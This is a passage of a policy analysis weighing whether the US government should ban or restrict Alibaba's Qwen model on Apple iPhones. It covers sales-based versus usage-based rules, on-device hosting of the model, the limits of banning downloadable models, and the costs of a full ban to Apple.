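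A ban on Qwen in iPhones sold outside China would also put little burden on Apple, which uses ChatGPT in those phones. It would prevent Qwen from spreading beyond China-only devices, as the senators feared memory chips would, according to IANS. It would do nothing about Chinese users' data, censorship or Alibaba's income. It would also need careful wording, because a phone bought in Shanghai appears to keep access to Qwen when its owner travels. A rule based on where Apple sells phones would leave that access in place. To remove it, the rule would have to cover where people use their phones, which would require Apple to switch Qwen off at the American border.

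The US government could also press Apple to run a downloaded version of Qwen itself, as Airbnb does, and stop sending requests to Alibaba. This would address the concern about Alibaba's access to data more directly than a ban on foreign sales. But Apple would need new Chinese approvals, and if the model were too large for the phone, a Chinese cloud company might have to host it. The Chinese state might also still have access to the requests.

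Openly available models also limit what a wider ban could achieve. Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies* (2026) quotes Chan, the Brookings scholar, as saying that Washington cannot effectively ban models anyone can download, and that trying could raise free-speech issues. The iPhone deal is easier to block than the models because it depends on a contract and on Alibaba's service.

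A full ban is the only option that would end American involvement in distributing Qwen's censored answers. Someone who considers that involvement wrong in itself may not mind that a ban would have little effect on Huawei or the AI race. But a ban looks like a poor way to slow China's AI development. It would remove a modest benefit to Alibaba at a potentially large cost to Apple, and Alibaba could still buy the American chips that regulators have approved. The case for a ban would be much stronger if the contract showed that Apple was giving Alibaba valuable technology, or if the government produced evidence that Alibaba was using the partnership to help China's military.
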